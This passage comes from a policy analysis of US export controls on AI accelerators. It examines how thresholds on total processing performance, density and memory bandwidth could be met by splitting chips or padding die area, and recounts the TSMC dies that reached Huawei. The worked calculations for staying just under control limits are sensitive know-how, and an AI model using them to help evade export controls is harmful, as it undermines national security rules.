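Leaving the memory stacks out of the area calculation makes a chip's density much higher. An H100 has five stacks. If each contained eight memory dies of about 100 square millimetres, counting them all would add 4,000 square millimetres and lower the chip's density from 19.4 to about 3.3. A quarter of the chip, with its share of the memory, would then move from 3A090.a into the lighter tier with no change in its computing performance.

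Planar dies do not count toward the area used to calculate performance density, so a maker cannot lower the density by adding nearly blank dies from an old, inexpensive planar process to the package. The quarter of an H100, with a TPP of 3,960, would need more than 2,475 square millimetres to get its density below 1.6, about 2,270 more than it has. The extra area has to come from a non-planar process, which costs much more. Older non-planar processes of the 16- and 12-nanometre generations still count, so some padding with cheaper silicon remains possible. The added dies would have to be logic dies, though, and BIS would have good grounds to object to a blank one. BIS's answers do not cover a separate die that contains only cache. Its reason for excluding high-bandwidth memory suggests that it would exclude such a die too, even though cache on a logic die counts.

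Density is undefined for a package that contains only planar dies, because its applicable area is zero and TPP cannot be divided by zero. The exporter could argue that the chip has no density and therefore reaches no density limit. BIS could reply that a finite TPP on no area gives a density above any limit. The published answers do not address the case. The limit of 4,800 on TPP alone applies under either reading, so if the exporter is correct, a planar package could have a TPP of up to 4,799 without a licence.

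Such a package would have some use. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a planar chip for running AI models, did 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 736. Six such dies would total about 4,400. But that chip worked only with whole numbers and was unsuited to training, and newer transistors need much less energy for the same work. Chinese buyers would also have little reason to import planar chips, since Chinese foundries can already make more advanced ones. ICLE, a US research centre, notes that in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese foundry SMIC.

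Adding even one small non-planar die to such a package reverses the result. The TPP of the planar dies still counts, but the area includes only the new die. With a total TPP of 4,400 and a non-planar link die of 100 square millimetres, the density is 44, more than twice that of an H100. This figure does not measure how advanced the silicon is. The effect is limited to unusual designs, but anyone designing a package to pass the test would have to know about it.

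### Adding area instead of cutting

A designer can also lower a chip's density by making it larger. At a TPP of 4,799, one below the upper limit, the arithmetic is:

4,799 / 5.92 ≈ 811 square millimetres, and

4,799 / 1.6 ≈ 3,000 square millimetres.

The chip moves from 3A090.a to 3A090.b with a die area of slightly more than 811 square millimetres, and leaves 3A090 altogether with slightly more than 3,000. BIS counts the area of all logic dies in a package, so the designer may spread the area over several. The equipment that prints circuits on wafers can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at once. A single die can therefore get a chip into the lighter tier, since 811 square millimetres is almost exactly the size of the H100's die, but leaving the entry takes at least four dies of nearly the largest possible size.

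This tactic requires more silicon. To supply a total TPP of T at a density of D, a maker needs T/D square millimetres of logic, however many chips it divides that area among. The ways of staying outside 3A090 require very different amounts of silicon. The following figures are for a buyer who wants the TPP of one H100.

| How each chip stays outside 3A090 | Chips needed | Total logic area (mm²) |
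|---|---|---|
| TPP below 1,600, at the H100's density | 10 | 814 |
| TPP below 2,400, density below 3.2 | 7 | Over 4,900 |
| TPP below 4,800, density below 1.6 | 4 | Nearly 9,900 or more |

Splitting an accelerator into smaller chips uses by far the least silicon. Making larger, less dense chips takes six to twelve times as much, but the buyer has fewer chips to connect.

Nvidia nevertheless chose low density for its main product for China after 2023. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, but with much less of its arithmetic available. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368 and its density is about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. With 1.4 per cent more arithmetic, the H20 would have reached a TPP of 2,400, where the density limit drops to 1.6, and 3A090.b would have applied. Del Sozzo and colleagues name two smaller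 Nvidia chips, the L20 and the L2, that were also exportable under these limits. Nvidia's published speeds give the L20 a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of about 3.1, just below 3.2. The L2 has a density of roughly 5, but its TPP is about 1,540, and the density limit does not apply below 1,600.

The three chips show how closely a manufacturer will design to the limits, and each stays under a different one. None was designed as a piece of a larger processor, to be recombined with others. The L2's TPP is the closest to that of one piece of an H100 split into ten, but the L2 has no fast links to other accelerators and uses slower graphics memory. Nvidia probably preferred the H20 as its main product because it could reuse the H100 die, whereas a small chip with fast links would have required a new design. A company without such a die might choose differently.

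The H20 was also better than you would expect from its TPP. Its memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second, against about 3,350 for the H100. Seven H20s have slightly more TPP than one H100 and over eight times the memory bandwidth, plus fast links. The H20's strength was inference, or running a finished model to answer requests (Phenomenal World, 2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the limits, but the US government blocked its sale before later allowing sales again. BIS had no published limit on memory bandwidth at the time, so officials had to intervene against a particular product.

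H20 buyers paid more for their computing power. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, and 2.57 times as much as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Part of the difference comes from the B300's newer design. But the H200 is from the same generation as the H20 and offered about twice as much TPP per dollar. That gap is a rough measure of how much buyers lost because Nvidia had switched off most of the H20's arithmetic capacity. These figures exaggerate the disadvantage for buyers who mainly need memory bandwidth, because they only cover TPP.

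### What the density test costs, and a proposed alternative

Chip designers normally try to do more work on less silicon, but a density limit gives them a reason to spread the same work over more. In the talk *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability*, Ning (2025) argued that the US limits run against usual design practice and make chips more expensive to manufacture. One reason for the higher cost is that defects are scattered over a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. A manufacturer that enlarges a die to lower its density therefore pays for more silicon per die and discards a larger share of the dies after testing.

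A related objection is that density depends on the manufacturing process. Two chips may each have a TPP of 2,000, the same memory and the same links, and be indistinguishable in use. If one maker has a newer process and needs only 300 square millimetres, the density is 6.7 and 3A090.a applies. If the other needs 700, the density is 2.9 and the chip is outside the entry. BIS can reply that the smaller chip is cheaper to make in large numbers, which is what matters if the worry is a buyer with many small chips. Density is less convincing as a measure of what a single chip can do.

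Exporters also raised practical problems with BIS. One pointed out that the die area on a manufacturer's specification sheet may not match BIS's definition. Another asked what a seller should do if it had not designed the chip and did not know its density. BIS answered that a seller using the Notified Advanced Computing procedure could authorise BIS to ask the designer, and that in most cases BIS would probably have the figure already. That seems adequate for well-known products, but it would help less with a new chip from a small company, which a deliberately split accelerator might well be.

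Some companies had made a more general complaint to BIS about the 2022 rule, that it was too complex. BIS replied that focused controls can be more complicated than broad ones but restrict less civilian trade. It also said it would review its numerical limits regularly because they might need to change. BIS added the density test mainly out of concern that buyers would combine smaller chips, and the ten-piece calculation partly supports that concern.

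Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched through chip designs that complied with the rules on TPP, link bandwidth and density, and compared them with a restricted chip. The best compliant designs were 4 per cent faster at prefill, the stage of inference in which the chip processes a user's whole request at once, and 27 per cent faster at decoding, in which it produces the answer piece by piece. Prefill speed depends mostly on arithmetic. Decoding is usually limited by memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model from memory again for each piece.

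One would expect this result from limits on arithmetic. A designer who may not add TPP can still use silicon for cache and memory connections, and added cache even helps a chip pass the density test, because it counts as area. The result concerns chip design rather than splitting, but it suggests that compliant pieces need not be poor at inference when joined. The gains may well be smaller for training, which relies more on arithmetic and on communication between chips.

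Ning and Wentzlaff propose that regulators add features of a chip's internal design to the existing measures. When they grouped designs by theoretical computing performance alone, the speeds within a group varied widely. Adding architectural limits made the range up to 42.4 times narrower, so a regulator could predict a chip's actual speed much better. They also argue that such limits could define gaming chips by their construction, so BIS would no longer have to rely on how a company markets them. This would make the rules more accurate for a single chip, but it would not by itself solve the problem of quantity, because a buyer can still combine the speeds of many chips even if the regulator predicts each one correctly.

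### The review ceilings of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added memory bandwidth to its per-chip tests for processors in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip qualifies for case-by-case review, instead of a presumption that BIS will refuse the licence, if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips below both limits still need a licence. The limits apply to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is much closer to both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000.

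BIS's definition of memory bandwidth covers both the memory stacks inside the package and any ordinary memory outside it. If a chip reaches some of its memory through the links that connect it to other devices, the exporter may count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth instead, but must count it as one or the other. Applicants must report interconnect bandwidth, which excludes links between circuits in the same package, and a laboratory must confirm the figure, but there is no ceiling on it. A designer could in principle stay under the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 by moving some memory behind a fast link. Officials would see the high interconnect figure in the application and could refuse it, since they decide each case individually.

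If a maker splits a chip and its memory equally into n pieces, each piece has 1/n of the TPP and 1/n of the memory bandwidth. The B300 exceeds both ceilings, with a TPP of about 56,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second. Splitting it into two pieces is enough to meet the memory bandwidth ceiling, but meeting the TPP ceiling takes three. A buyer can still run a model across all three pieces, storing a third of it in each piece's memory and reading the parts at the same time, which restores the original total bandwidth.

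Nvidia came close to proposing such a product. Press reports in 2025 described the B30A, a planned chip for China, as a single-die version of the B300 with about half its computing power. Halving the B300's figures gives a TPP of about 28,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second. The B30A would thus be well below the memory ceiling but exceed the TPP ceiling by a third. Its TPP is that high because the highest TPP of any number format counts, and Nvidia made the B300 especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the same half-chip would have a TPP of about 18,000 to 20,000, just under the ceiling. Nvidia could probably get the chip below the ceiling of 21,000 by switching off a little over a quarter of its 4-bit capacity.

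It would then face another obstacle, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule restricts the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, on 15 January 2026. A chip made specially for China, such as the B30A, was not available there. The detailed conditions also require applicants to state how many units they have shipped to American customers and to explain any change in the model's specifications since its launch, and they cap exports based on those American sales. A company that split an accelerator for the Chinese market would first have to sell the pieces in the United States, where customers could buy the undivided chip.

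These conditions are a better defence against splitting than the two ceilings, because they depend on a product's history and sales rather than on how much of it is in one package. They also come with a policy that makes splitting less attractive, since a buyer with access to H200s has little reason to join much smaller chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that, before the United States agreed to H200 sales, the best chip Nvidia could export had 1/23.6 of the B300's TPP. The B300 has only 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, so four chips could match it on paper instead of 24. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described the H200 as still well suited to large-scale training, and cited an estimate that Chinese companies could buy nearly a million of them under the policy.

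That changes if BIS refuses the licences or the buyer cannot meet the conditions. A data-centre chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside 3A090, so its maker does not have to apply for a licence under this policy, send samples to a laboratory or show any American sales. The ten-piece H100 would be such a chip, and the January ceilings do not affect it.

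## Rejoining small dies inside one package

An H100 cut into ten dies stays outside 3A090 only if each die has its own package, because US law counts all the dies in a package together. A rule that limited each die separately would let engineers put all ten in one package. How effective such a rule could be depends on how closely several joined dies can match one large die. The leading accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei already contain several dies, so there is good evidence on this.

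### Why chipmakers split dies anyway

The H100's die is close to the 858-square-millimetre limit of the lithography machines that print circuits, so a larger processor needs a second die. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, notes that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, joins two dies, each about as large as those machines can print.

Manufacturers also have a reason to use dies well below the maximum, which is yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A that have no defect is:

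yield = exp(−D × A).

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a plausible rate for a mature advanced process, the results are as follows.

| Area of each die (mm²) | Yield | Silicon needed for 800 mm² of working dies (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 45% | 1,780 |
| 400 | 67% | 1,190 |
| 200 | 82% | 980 |

If a manufacturer tests the small dies before joining them, one defect spoils 200 square millimetres of silicon instead of 800. Without that test, splitting the die would not improve the yield, because it does not reduce the number of defects. The chance that four untested dies of 200 square millimetres all worked would be 0.82⁴, or 45 per cent, the same as for the large die.

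The formula overstates how much silicon accelerators lose to defects, because a maker can switch off a defective part of a die and sell the rest. Each compute die in AMD's MI300X has 40 compute units, according to Wccftech, a hardware news site, but only 38 are active, according to Tom's Hardware. Small dies therefore still save silicon, but less than the table suggests.

AMD's white paper on chiplets (2024) adds that a designer can make each die in the process that suits it best and use the same die in several products. AMD did this with the MI300 series. Its slides in *Enabling heterogenous integration through chiplet architectures* (2024) describe a version with six accelerator dies and three general-purpose processor dies, while the MI300X has eight accelerator dies. Besides the slower and less efficient links, the white paper lists two drawbacks: packaging costs more, and assembly can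 ruin working dies.

A multi-die design is not evidence of evasion. Researchers were proposing multi-die AI accelerators before the first US chip limits, and Shao (2019) gave the lower manufacturing cost of small chiplets as one reason. Very small dies would be a little more suspicious, because the savings diminish as dies get smaller. Going from 200 to 80 square millimetres at the same defect rate raises the yield only from 82 to 92 per cent, and each extra die needs links. But AMD's compute dies measure only about 115 square millimetres, so even very small dies would be weak evidence of evasion.

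### Four ways to join dies

The cheapest method connects the dies through the organic substrate, the laminate of resin and copper wiring at the base of most packages. The manufacturer puts small bumps of solder on each die, turns it face down and melts the bumps onto the substrate. The bumps have to be roughly a tenth of a millimetre apart, which leaves room for relatively few wires, so each wire has to carry data very fast.

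A silicon interposer is a thin slice of silicon that allows much finer wiring, because a foundry makes it with chip-making equipment. The manufacturer bonds the dies side by side onto the interposer with smaller bumps, then bonds the interposer to the organic substrate. Vertical connections through the silicon carry power and outside signals. The interposer has to extend under all the dies and memory stacks, so it is large and expensive.

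With silicon bridges, the manufacturer puts small pieces of silicon only where two dies meet and uses cheaper material elsewhere. The links between dies are about as good as those on an interposer, but assembly requires precise alignment. Nvidia's Blackwell uses silicon bridges to connect its two dies.

Direct bonding, also called hybrid bonding, joins dies face to face in a stack. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat and presses them together, so that the copper contacts fuse without solder. A spacing of 9 micrometres allows more than 10,000 contacts per square millimetre. The main difficulty is heat, because a lower die's heat has to escape through the die above it.

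The design targets in UCIe, an industry standard for links between chiplets, allow a rough comparison. They are the same for interposers and bridges. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| Method | Spacing of contacts (micrometres) | Bandwidth | Energy per bit (picojoules) | Delay in the link circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic substrate | 100–130 | Up to about 220 GB/s per mm of die edge | About 0.5 | About 2 nanoseconds |
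| Silicon interposer | 25–55 | Up to about 1,300 GB/s per mm of die edge | About 0.25 | About 2 nanoseconds |
| Silicon bridge | 25–55 | Up to about 1,300 GB/s per mm of die edge | About 0.25 | About 2 nanoseconds |
| Direct bonding | 9 or less | About 4,000 GB/s per mm² of die surface | Under 0.05 | Under 2 nanoseconds |

*MCM-GPU* (Arunkumar, Bolotin and colleagues, 2017) estimates that moving one bit takes about 0.08 picojoules within a die, 0.5 within a package, 10 on a circuit board and 250 between computers. Nvidia says the link between the two Blackwell dies can carry 10 terabytes, or 80 trillion bits, per second. At 0.5 picojoules per bit, that traffic takes about 40 watts, roughly 3 per cent of the 1,400 watts a B300 can draw. The same traffic would take about 800 watts across a circuit board.

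The delays in the table cover only the link circuits. Data also has to travel to the edge of one die and from the edge of the next, often through queues. Arunkumar and colleagues assumed 32 nanoseconds for each step between dies, and a memory access takes longer than that.

### One processor or several

The designer must also decide whether the package should appear to software as one processor. If so, all the memory has a single set of addresses, and the hardware distributes work among the dies. A programmer can then run existing code without knowing how many dies there are. The designer can instead present each die as a separate processor, which is simpler to build but leaves the programmer to divide the work and the data.

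Blackwell appears to software as one graphics processor (GPU), but recent versions of Nvidia's software also let programmers assign data and work to a particular die. Wccftech reports that users of AMD's MI350 series can run its eight compute dies as a single accelerator or divide them into groups of four, two or one. A legal limit on whatever software treats as one processor would therefore be easy to avoid by changing a setting.

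Treating the dies as one processor creates traffic between them. If data is spread evenly across the memory of n dies, a fraction (n − 1)/n of each die's memory accesses go to other dies. That is half for two dies, three-quarters for four, and nine-tenths for ten. Caching recently used data close to the arithmetic units can greatly reduce this traffic, and so can storing data near the die that uses it.

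### Simulations of multi-die processors

Arunkumar and colleagues at Nvidia and several universities published the best-known early study of this problem. They simulated a GPU with 256 arithmetic blocks, split evenly across four dies, and assumed that the largest buildable single die would hold 128. The design had 3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and links of 768 gigabytes per second connected the dies in a ring.

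With no other changes, the links were a serious bottleneck. Programs that used memory heavily ran 40 per cent slower than with links of 6 terabytes per second, and halving the links to 384 gigabytes per second raised the loss to 57 per cent. Arunkumar and colleagues then made three changes:

- They gave each die a cache for data from the other dies.
- They assigned neighbouring pieces of work to the same die, because these often use the same data.
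- They stored each block of data in the memory of the die that first used it.

The cache alone made the processor 5.2 per cent faster, while neither of the other changes helped by itself. All three changes together made it 22.8 per cent faster and cut the traffic between dies to a fifth. The improved design came within 10 per cent of the speed of a hypothetical single die with all 256 blocks. It was 45.5 per cent faster than the largest die that could be built, and 26.8 per cent faster than two separate GPUs on a board with the same total resources.

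These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The 48 test programs came largely from science, graph analysis and older kinds of machine learning, and the study predates today's large language models. The separate GPUs shared a link of only 256 gigabytes per second, far slower than current ones. But the general approach has held up, and Nvidia later built much faster links than those in the simulation.

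A strict per-die limit might also require far more than four dies. Ibáñez Bolado, Pérez Pavón and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and conquer*, simulated a GPU with 512 arithmetic blocks and split it into increasing numbers of dies connected in a ring. With 16 dies it ran at 0.76 times the speed of the four-die version, and with 64 at 0.59 times. The average delay for messages between dies rose almost fourfold with 16 dies and sixteenfold with 64, because messages had to pass through more dies and compete for the same links.

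Much of that loss comes from the ring. A message travels an average of 4.3 steps on a ring of 16 dies, but only 2.1 on a four-by-four torus, a grid whose opposite edges also connect, where it can take several routes. Ibáñez Bolado and colleagues found that a 16-die torus with 256 blocks was 2.4 times as fast as an existing multi-die design with the same number of blocks, and used less than a quarter of the energy. The result suggests that using many dies need not make a processor slow, but it assumes that a manufacturer can build all the necessary links, and no one has yet confirmed it on a real chip of this kind.

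### Measurements on Nvidia's Blackwell

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs*. They tested eight B300s, restricting a program to one die and comparing its access to that die's memory with its access to the other die's memory.

| Test with one die active | Same die | Other die |
|---|---|---|
| Delay when reading from memory | 295 ns | 489 ns |
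| Delay when reading cached data | 136 ns | 139 ns |
| Speed when reading large amounts from memory | 3,628 GB/s | 2,646 GB/s |

Reading from memory attached to the other die adds about 190 nanoseconds and lowers bandwidth to 73 per cent of its same-die level. Once the data is in cache, the difference almost disappears, apparently because the reading die keeps its own copy. But writing to the other die was 34 per cent slower even when the data was small enough to fit in cache.

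In normal use the B300 spreads data over the memory of both dies, and both dies work at once. Wang and colleagues measured a total read speed of 6,975 gigabytes per second this way. When they measured each die separately, reading only its own memory, the two speeds added up to 7,271 gigabytes per second. The difference of about 4 per cent is probably the best available estimate of how much memory bandwidth is lost to the split. It is only an estimate because there is no single-die B300 to compare with, and a die of that size would also have slow paths across it.

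Some operations lose more speed. In one test of matrix multiplication that repeatedly read the same model weights, assigning the data and the work to matching dies made it 1.37 times as fast, so the default arrangement reached only about 73 per cent of the achievable speed. Certain exchanges of data between GPUs became about 1.5 times as fast when Wang and colleagues kept the work on one die. For a large copy within one GPU, however, keeping the data on one die nearly halved the speed, because the program could no longer use the memory connections of both dies.

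Nvidia kept two compute dies in Rubin, Blackwell's successor. According to Epoch AI, it moved the circuits for outside communication to separate chiplets, which leaves more room on the main dies for arithmetic. Memory bandwidth rises from 8 to 22 terabytes per second, so the link between the dies has to carry more data. If data is spread evenly across both dies' memories and caches don't reduce the traffic, a quarter of the total memory bandwidth has to cross the link in each direction. That is 2 terabytes per second for Blackwell and 5.5 for Rubin. Blackwell's link can carry 5 each way, so Rubin would need a faster one.

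### AMD's stacked dies

AMD divides its accelerators into more pieces than Nvidia does. According to TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*, the MI300 series has up to eight compute dies stacked on four input-output dies. AMD joins the dies by direct bonding and places them on a silicon interposer alongside eight stacks of memory. Wccftech reports bandwidths of 2.1 terabytes per second between a compute die and the die beneath it, and 4.8 terabytes per second between the two halves of the package.

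These links are fast enough to keep up with the memory. AMD's August 2024 slides (AMD, 2024) list 42.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for eight MI300Xs, or 5.3 for each. If data is spread evenly across the memory stacks, half of the reads cross the middle of the package, or about 2.7 terabytes per second. These are published figures, not tests like those Wang and colleagues ran, so they are weak evidence about delays. But they make it unlikely that the links are the main limit on the chip.

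AMD rates the MI300X at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900. Each of its eight compute dies has a TPP of only about 2,600.

In January 2026, AMD presented the MI455X, the next large step in the series. AMD described a package of 12 compute and input-output dies that performs 40,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 160,000. Even if all 12 dies did arithmetic, each would average a TPP of more than 13,000. AMD's compute dies have thus become much more powerful, and chiplet designs do not necessarily keep the TPP per die low.

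### Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950

Huawei uses several dies partly to make up for a weaker manufacturing process. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI estimates that the best process the Chinese foundry SMIC has in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. Adding a second die doubles the number of transistors in a package without requiring a better process.

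The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each die and 752 trillion for the package. The package's TPP is therefore about 12,000, or three-quarters of an H100's.

The link between the two dies is much slower than Blackwell's. It carries 270 gigabytes per second in each direction, while each die can read its own memory at 1,600 gigabytes per second. If data were evenly divided between the two memories and caches did not help, half of each die's reads would come over the link. Each die could then read only about 540 gigabytes per second in total, a third of what its own memory can supply. The connection to the outside network, at 196 gigabytes per second per die, is about three-quarters as fast as the link inside the package.

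For heavy memory traffic, the 910C is closer to two processors that share a package than to one large processor. Zuo and colleagues at Huawei programmed it that way when running DeepSeek-R1, placing one of the model's many "experts" on each die. Experts are sub-networks, only a few of which process any given piece of text. They reported more output per unit of computing power than published results for the H100 and H800. The comparison is Huawei's own and depends on its fast multi-rack network, but it shows that a poor link between dies matters less when programmers can divide the work well.

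For the Ascend 950, Huawei reduced the dies to about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, because the 950 depends much more on SMIC, while many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. The formula above supports this. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the smaller die raises the yield from 51 to 67 per cent. At 0.3, an illustrative figure for a less mature process, the yield rises from 14 to 30 per cent.

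Huawei gave up some computing power by using smaller dies. The 950 does 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, a third less than the 910C's.

Huawei plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, for a fourfold gain overall. *Чип Huawei Ascend 960 создали с опережением графика, он вдвое быстрее предшественника* (Jin, 2026) reported in September that the company had produced the Ascend 960 ahead of schedule and that it was twice as fast as its predecessor. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950, and the 970 to use one with about 20 per cent more transistors per unit area. If so, higher transistor density provides only a factor of 1.2, and most of the rest has to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

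A reported Huawei patent describes a package with four chiplets (TrendForce, *Huawei's Quad-Chiplet 910D Reportedly Takes Shape with Advanced Packaging to Challenge NVIDIA*, June 2025), though the 950 that followed has two compute dies. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies vertically. Its first product to do so is a phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*). Epoch AI does not expect stacked logic dies in an Ascend chip before 2030.

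This strategy has several costs:

- **Power.** Joining dies does nothing to make their transistors more efficient. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reported that a teardown of another phone processor found denser circuits but a significant efficiency gap with foreign competitors. Two inefficient dies draw twice the power of one, and the package has to remove the heat.
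- **Assembly yield.** The 910C has two compute dies and eight memory stacks. If each of these ten parts had a 99 per cent chance of surviving assembly, 90 per cent of the packages would work. With 20 parts, as in the MI300X, the figure would be 82 per cent. Each failure also wastes good dies and scarce memory.
- **Capacity.** Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend packages in 2026, which requires about 3 million working compute dies and enough packaging lines to join them. High-bandwidth memory is scarcer still. One version of the 950 probably uses slower memory for that reason, and Epoch AI puts Huawei's total computing output for the year at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

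Packaging has helped Huawei build more powerful accelerators than a single SMIC die would allow, but the number the company can make is still limited.

### What a limit on each die would restrain

A rule that applied the US limit of 4,800 TPP to each die, and ignored the package, would treat these products very differently.

| Accelerator | Compute dies | TPP of the package | TPP of each compute die | Covered? |
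|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 15,800 | 15,800 | Yes |
| B300 | 2 | 56,000 | 28,000 | Yes |
| MI300X | 8 | 20,900 | 2,600 | No |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | 12,000 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Ascend 950 | 2 | 8,000 | 4,000 | No |

The MI300X would not be controlled, even though it has about a third more TPP than the H100. AMD would not have to change the accelerator, which it already sells in this form.

Regulators could apply the lower limit of 1,600 for dense chips to each die as well. The MI300X's compute dies would then be controlled, because their density is about 23. AMD could respond by splitting each die in two and putting 16 in each package. Nvidia would have to replace the B300's two dies with about 35. Assembly would be harder, but perhaps not prohibitively so. If each die had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, 97 per cent of the 35-die assemblies would work, but if the chance per die were 99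 per cent, only 70 per cent of them would.

The loss of speed would probably be modest for a company with good packaging. Blackwell loses about 4 per cent of its memory bandwidth, and the four-die simulation came within 10 per cent of an ideal single die. I expect larger losses with 16 or 35 dies, especially in software that nobody has adapted, but most of the performance would remain. A buyer would also compare the package with the best single die anyone can make, and a package can hold far more silicon.

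A company whose links between dies resembled those of the 910C would find the limit harder to avoid, because it would have to run the dies largely as separate processors. A per-die limit would therefore restrict companies mainly by how well they can package dies together, which is a poor guide to how much computing power they end up with.

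## Controlling dies before they are packaged

US law counts everything in the package, which avoids the weakness of a per-die limit. But a foundry often has to decide whether it needs a licence before the dies are packaged. Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung make dies for companies that design chips but own no factories, and many of these companies send the dies to an outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) company for packaging. The foundry may never see the finished product, so it cannot tell whether a small die will end up in a controlled package.

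Foundries also have trouble determining the TPP of a single die. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded, as CSET had earlier, that TPP is hard to determine from a design file. BIS added that a foundry's contract with the designer may forbid analysing the file at all. A foundry does know which manufacturing process it used and how large the die is, and BIS has gradually shifted its foundry rules towards these two facts.

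### The warning sign of 2023

In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a "red flag" that did not depend on what the customer told them. A product that would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory was very likely to need a licence. A foundry that noticed this had to investigate. If doubts remained, it was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

The warning level of 50 billion transistors turned out to be too high. Nvidia gives 80 billion transistors for the H100, so a quarter of one would have about 20 billion, yet it would still be controlled under 3A090 because of its performance density. BIS acknowledged in 2025 that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the limits, and that the warning sign did not help foundries with such orders. It also described how a customer could exploit this by ordering a die just below the warning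 level and hiring an OSAT company to build it into a package above the limits.

Reuters reported in June 2024 that two Chinese designers, MetaX and Enflame, had responded to the 2023 limits by submitting less powerful designs to TSMC late that year so that it could keep manufacturing for them. MetaX's reduced chip was the C280, and its stronger C500 had already sold out in China. Nvidia took the same approach with the H20, and nothing in the report suggests that MetaX or Enflame divided a processor. But TSMC relied heavily on what such customers told it about their designs, and that reliance soon went badly wrong with another order.

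### How Huawei obtained TSMC dies

In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive American goods and technology only under licence. In 2020 the United States extended the restriction to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September.

In October 2024 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to find out who made them, found a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main AI accelerator. TSMC informed the US Commerce Department. According to Reuters, TSMC also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a die Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo has ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines, so a large order for advanced dies may not have looked strange. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect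 business relationship with Huawei.

The die was made in TSMC's 7-nanometre process. It had an area of about 665 square millimetres and a TPP of about 6,000, like the dies in the later Ascend 910C, so it exceeded the 4,800 limit even before packaging. But its transistor count may have been below the warning level. Nvidia's A100, from the same TSMC process generation, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, 665 square millimetres would hold about 44 billion.

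Huawei received an estimated two to three million dies. CSIS, a Washington think-tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of them, citing government sources. A month later Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that nearly three million dies matched Sophgo's design. At 6,000 TPP each, two to three million dies have the same total TPP as roughly 760,000 to 1.1 million H100s. That is an upper bound, because Huawei loses some dies in assembly and needs scarce high-bandwidth memory for the rest. Still, Epoch AI's estimate implies that Huawei needs about three million working dies for its entire 2026 production.

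Within weeks, in November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers, Reuters reported. Huawei kept the dies it already had, according to CSIS. In January 2025 BIS added 16 organisations to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore, including Sophgo. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions.

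In this case, TSMC had relied on its customer to say what the die was and where it would go. A company splitting a processor could exploit the same weakness.

### The presumption of January 2025

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof for exports of advanced logic chips, meaning those made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or OSAT company that wants to export one must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centres. The presumption has no minimum die size, so it applies to a die of 50 square millimetres as well as to one of 800.

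The foundry or OSAT company can overcome the presumption if someone BIS trusts vouches for the chip. As BIS wrote it in 2025, the rule allowed four ways to do this, though BIS treats the two for designers as one.

| Who vouches | Who qualifies | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | 33 companies that BIS listed by name, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple | BIS has vetted the company and relies on its figures for TPP and performance density |
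| Authorised designer | Companies with headquarters in Taiwan or certain mostly allied countries, and no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China | The foundry reports the designer's identity, products and quantities to BIS every quarter |
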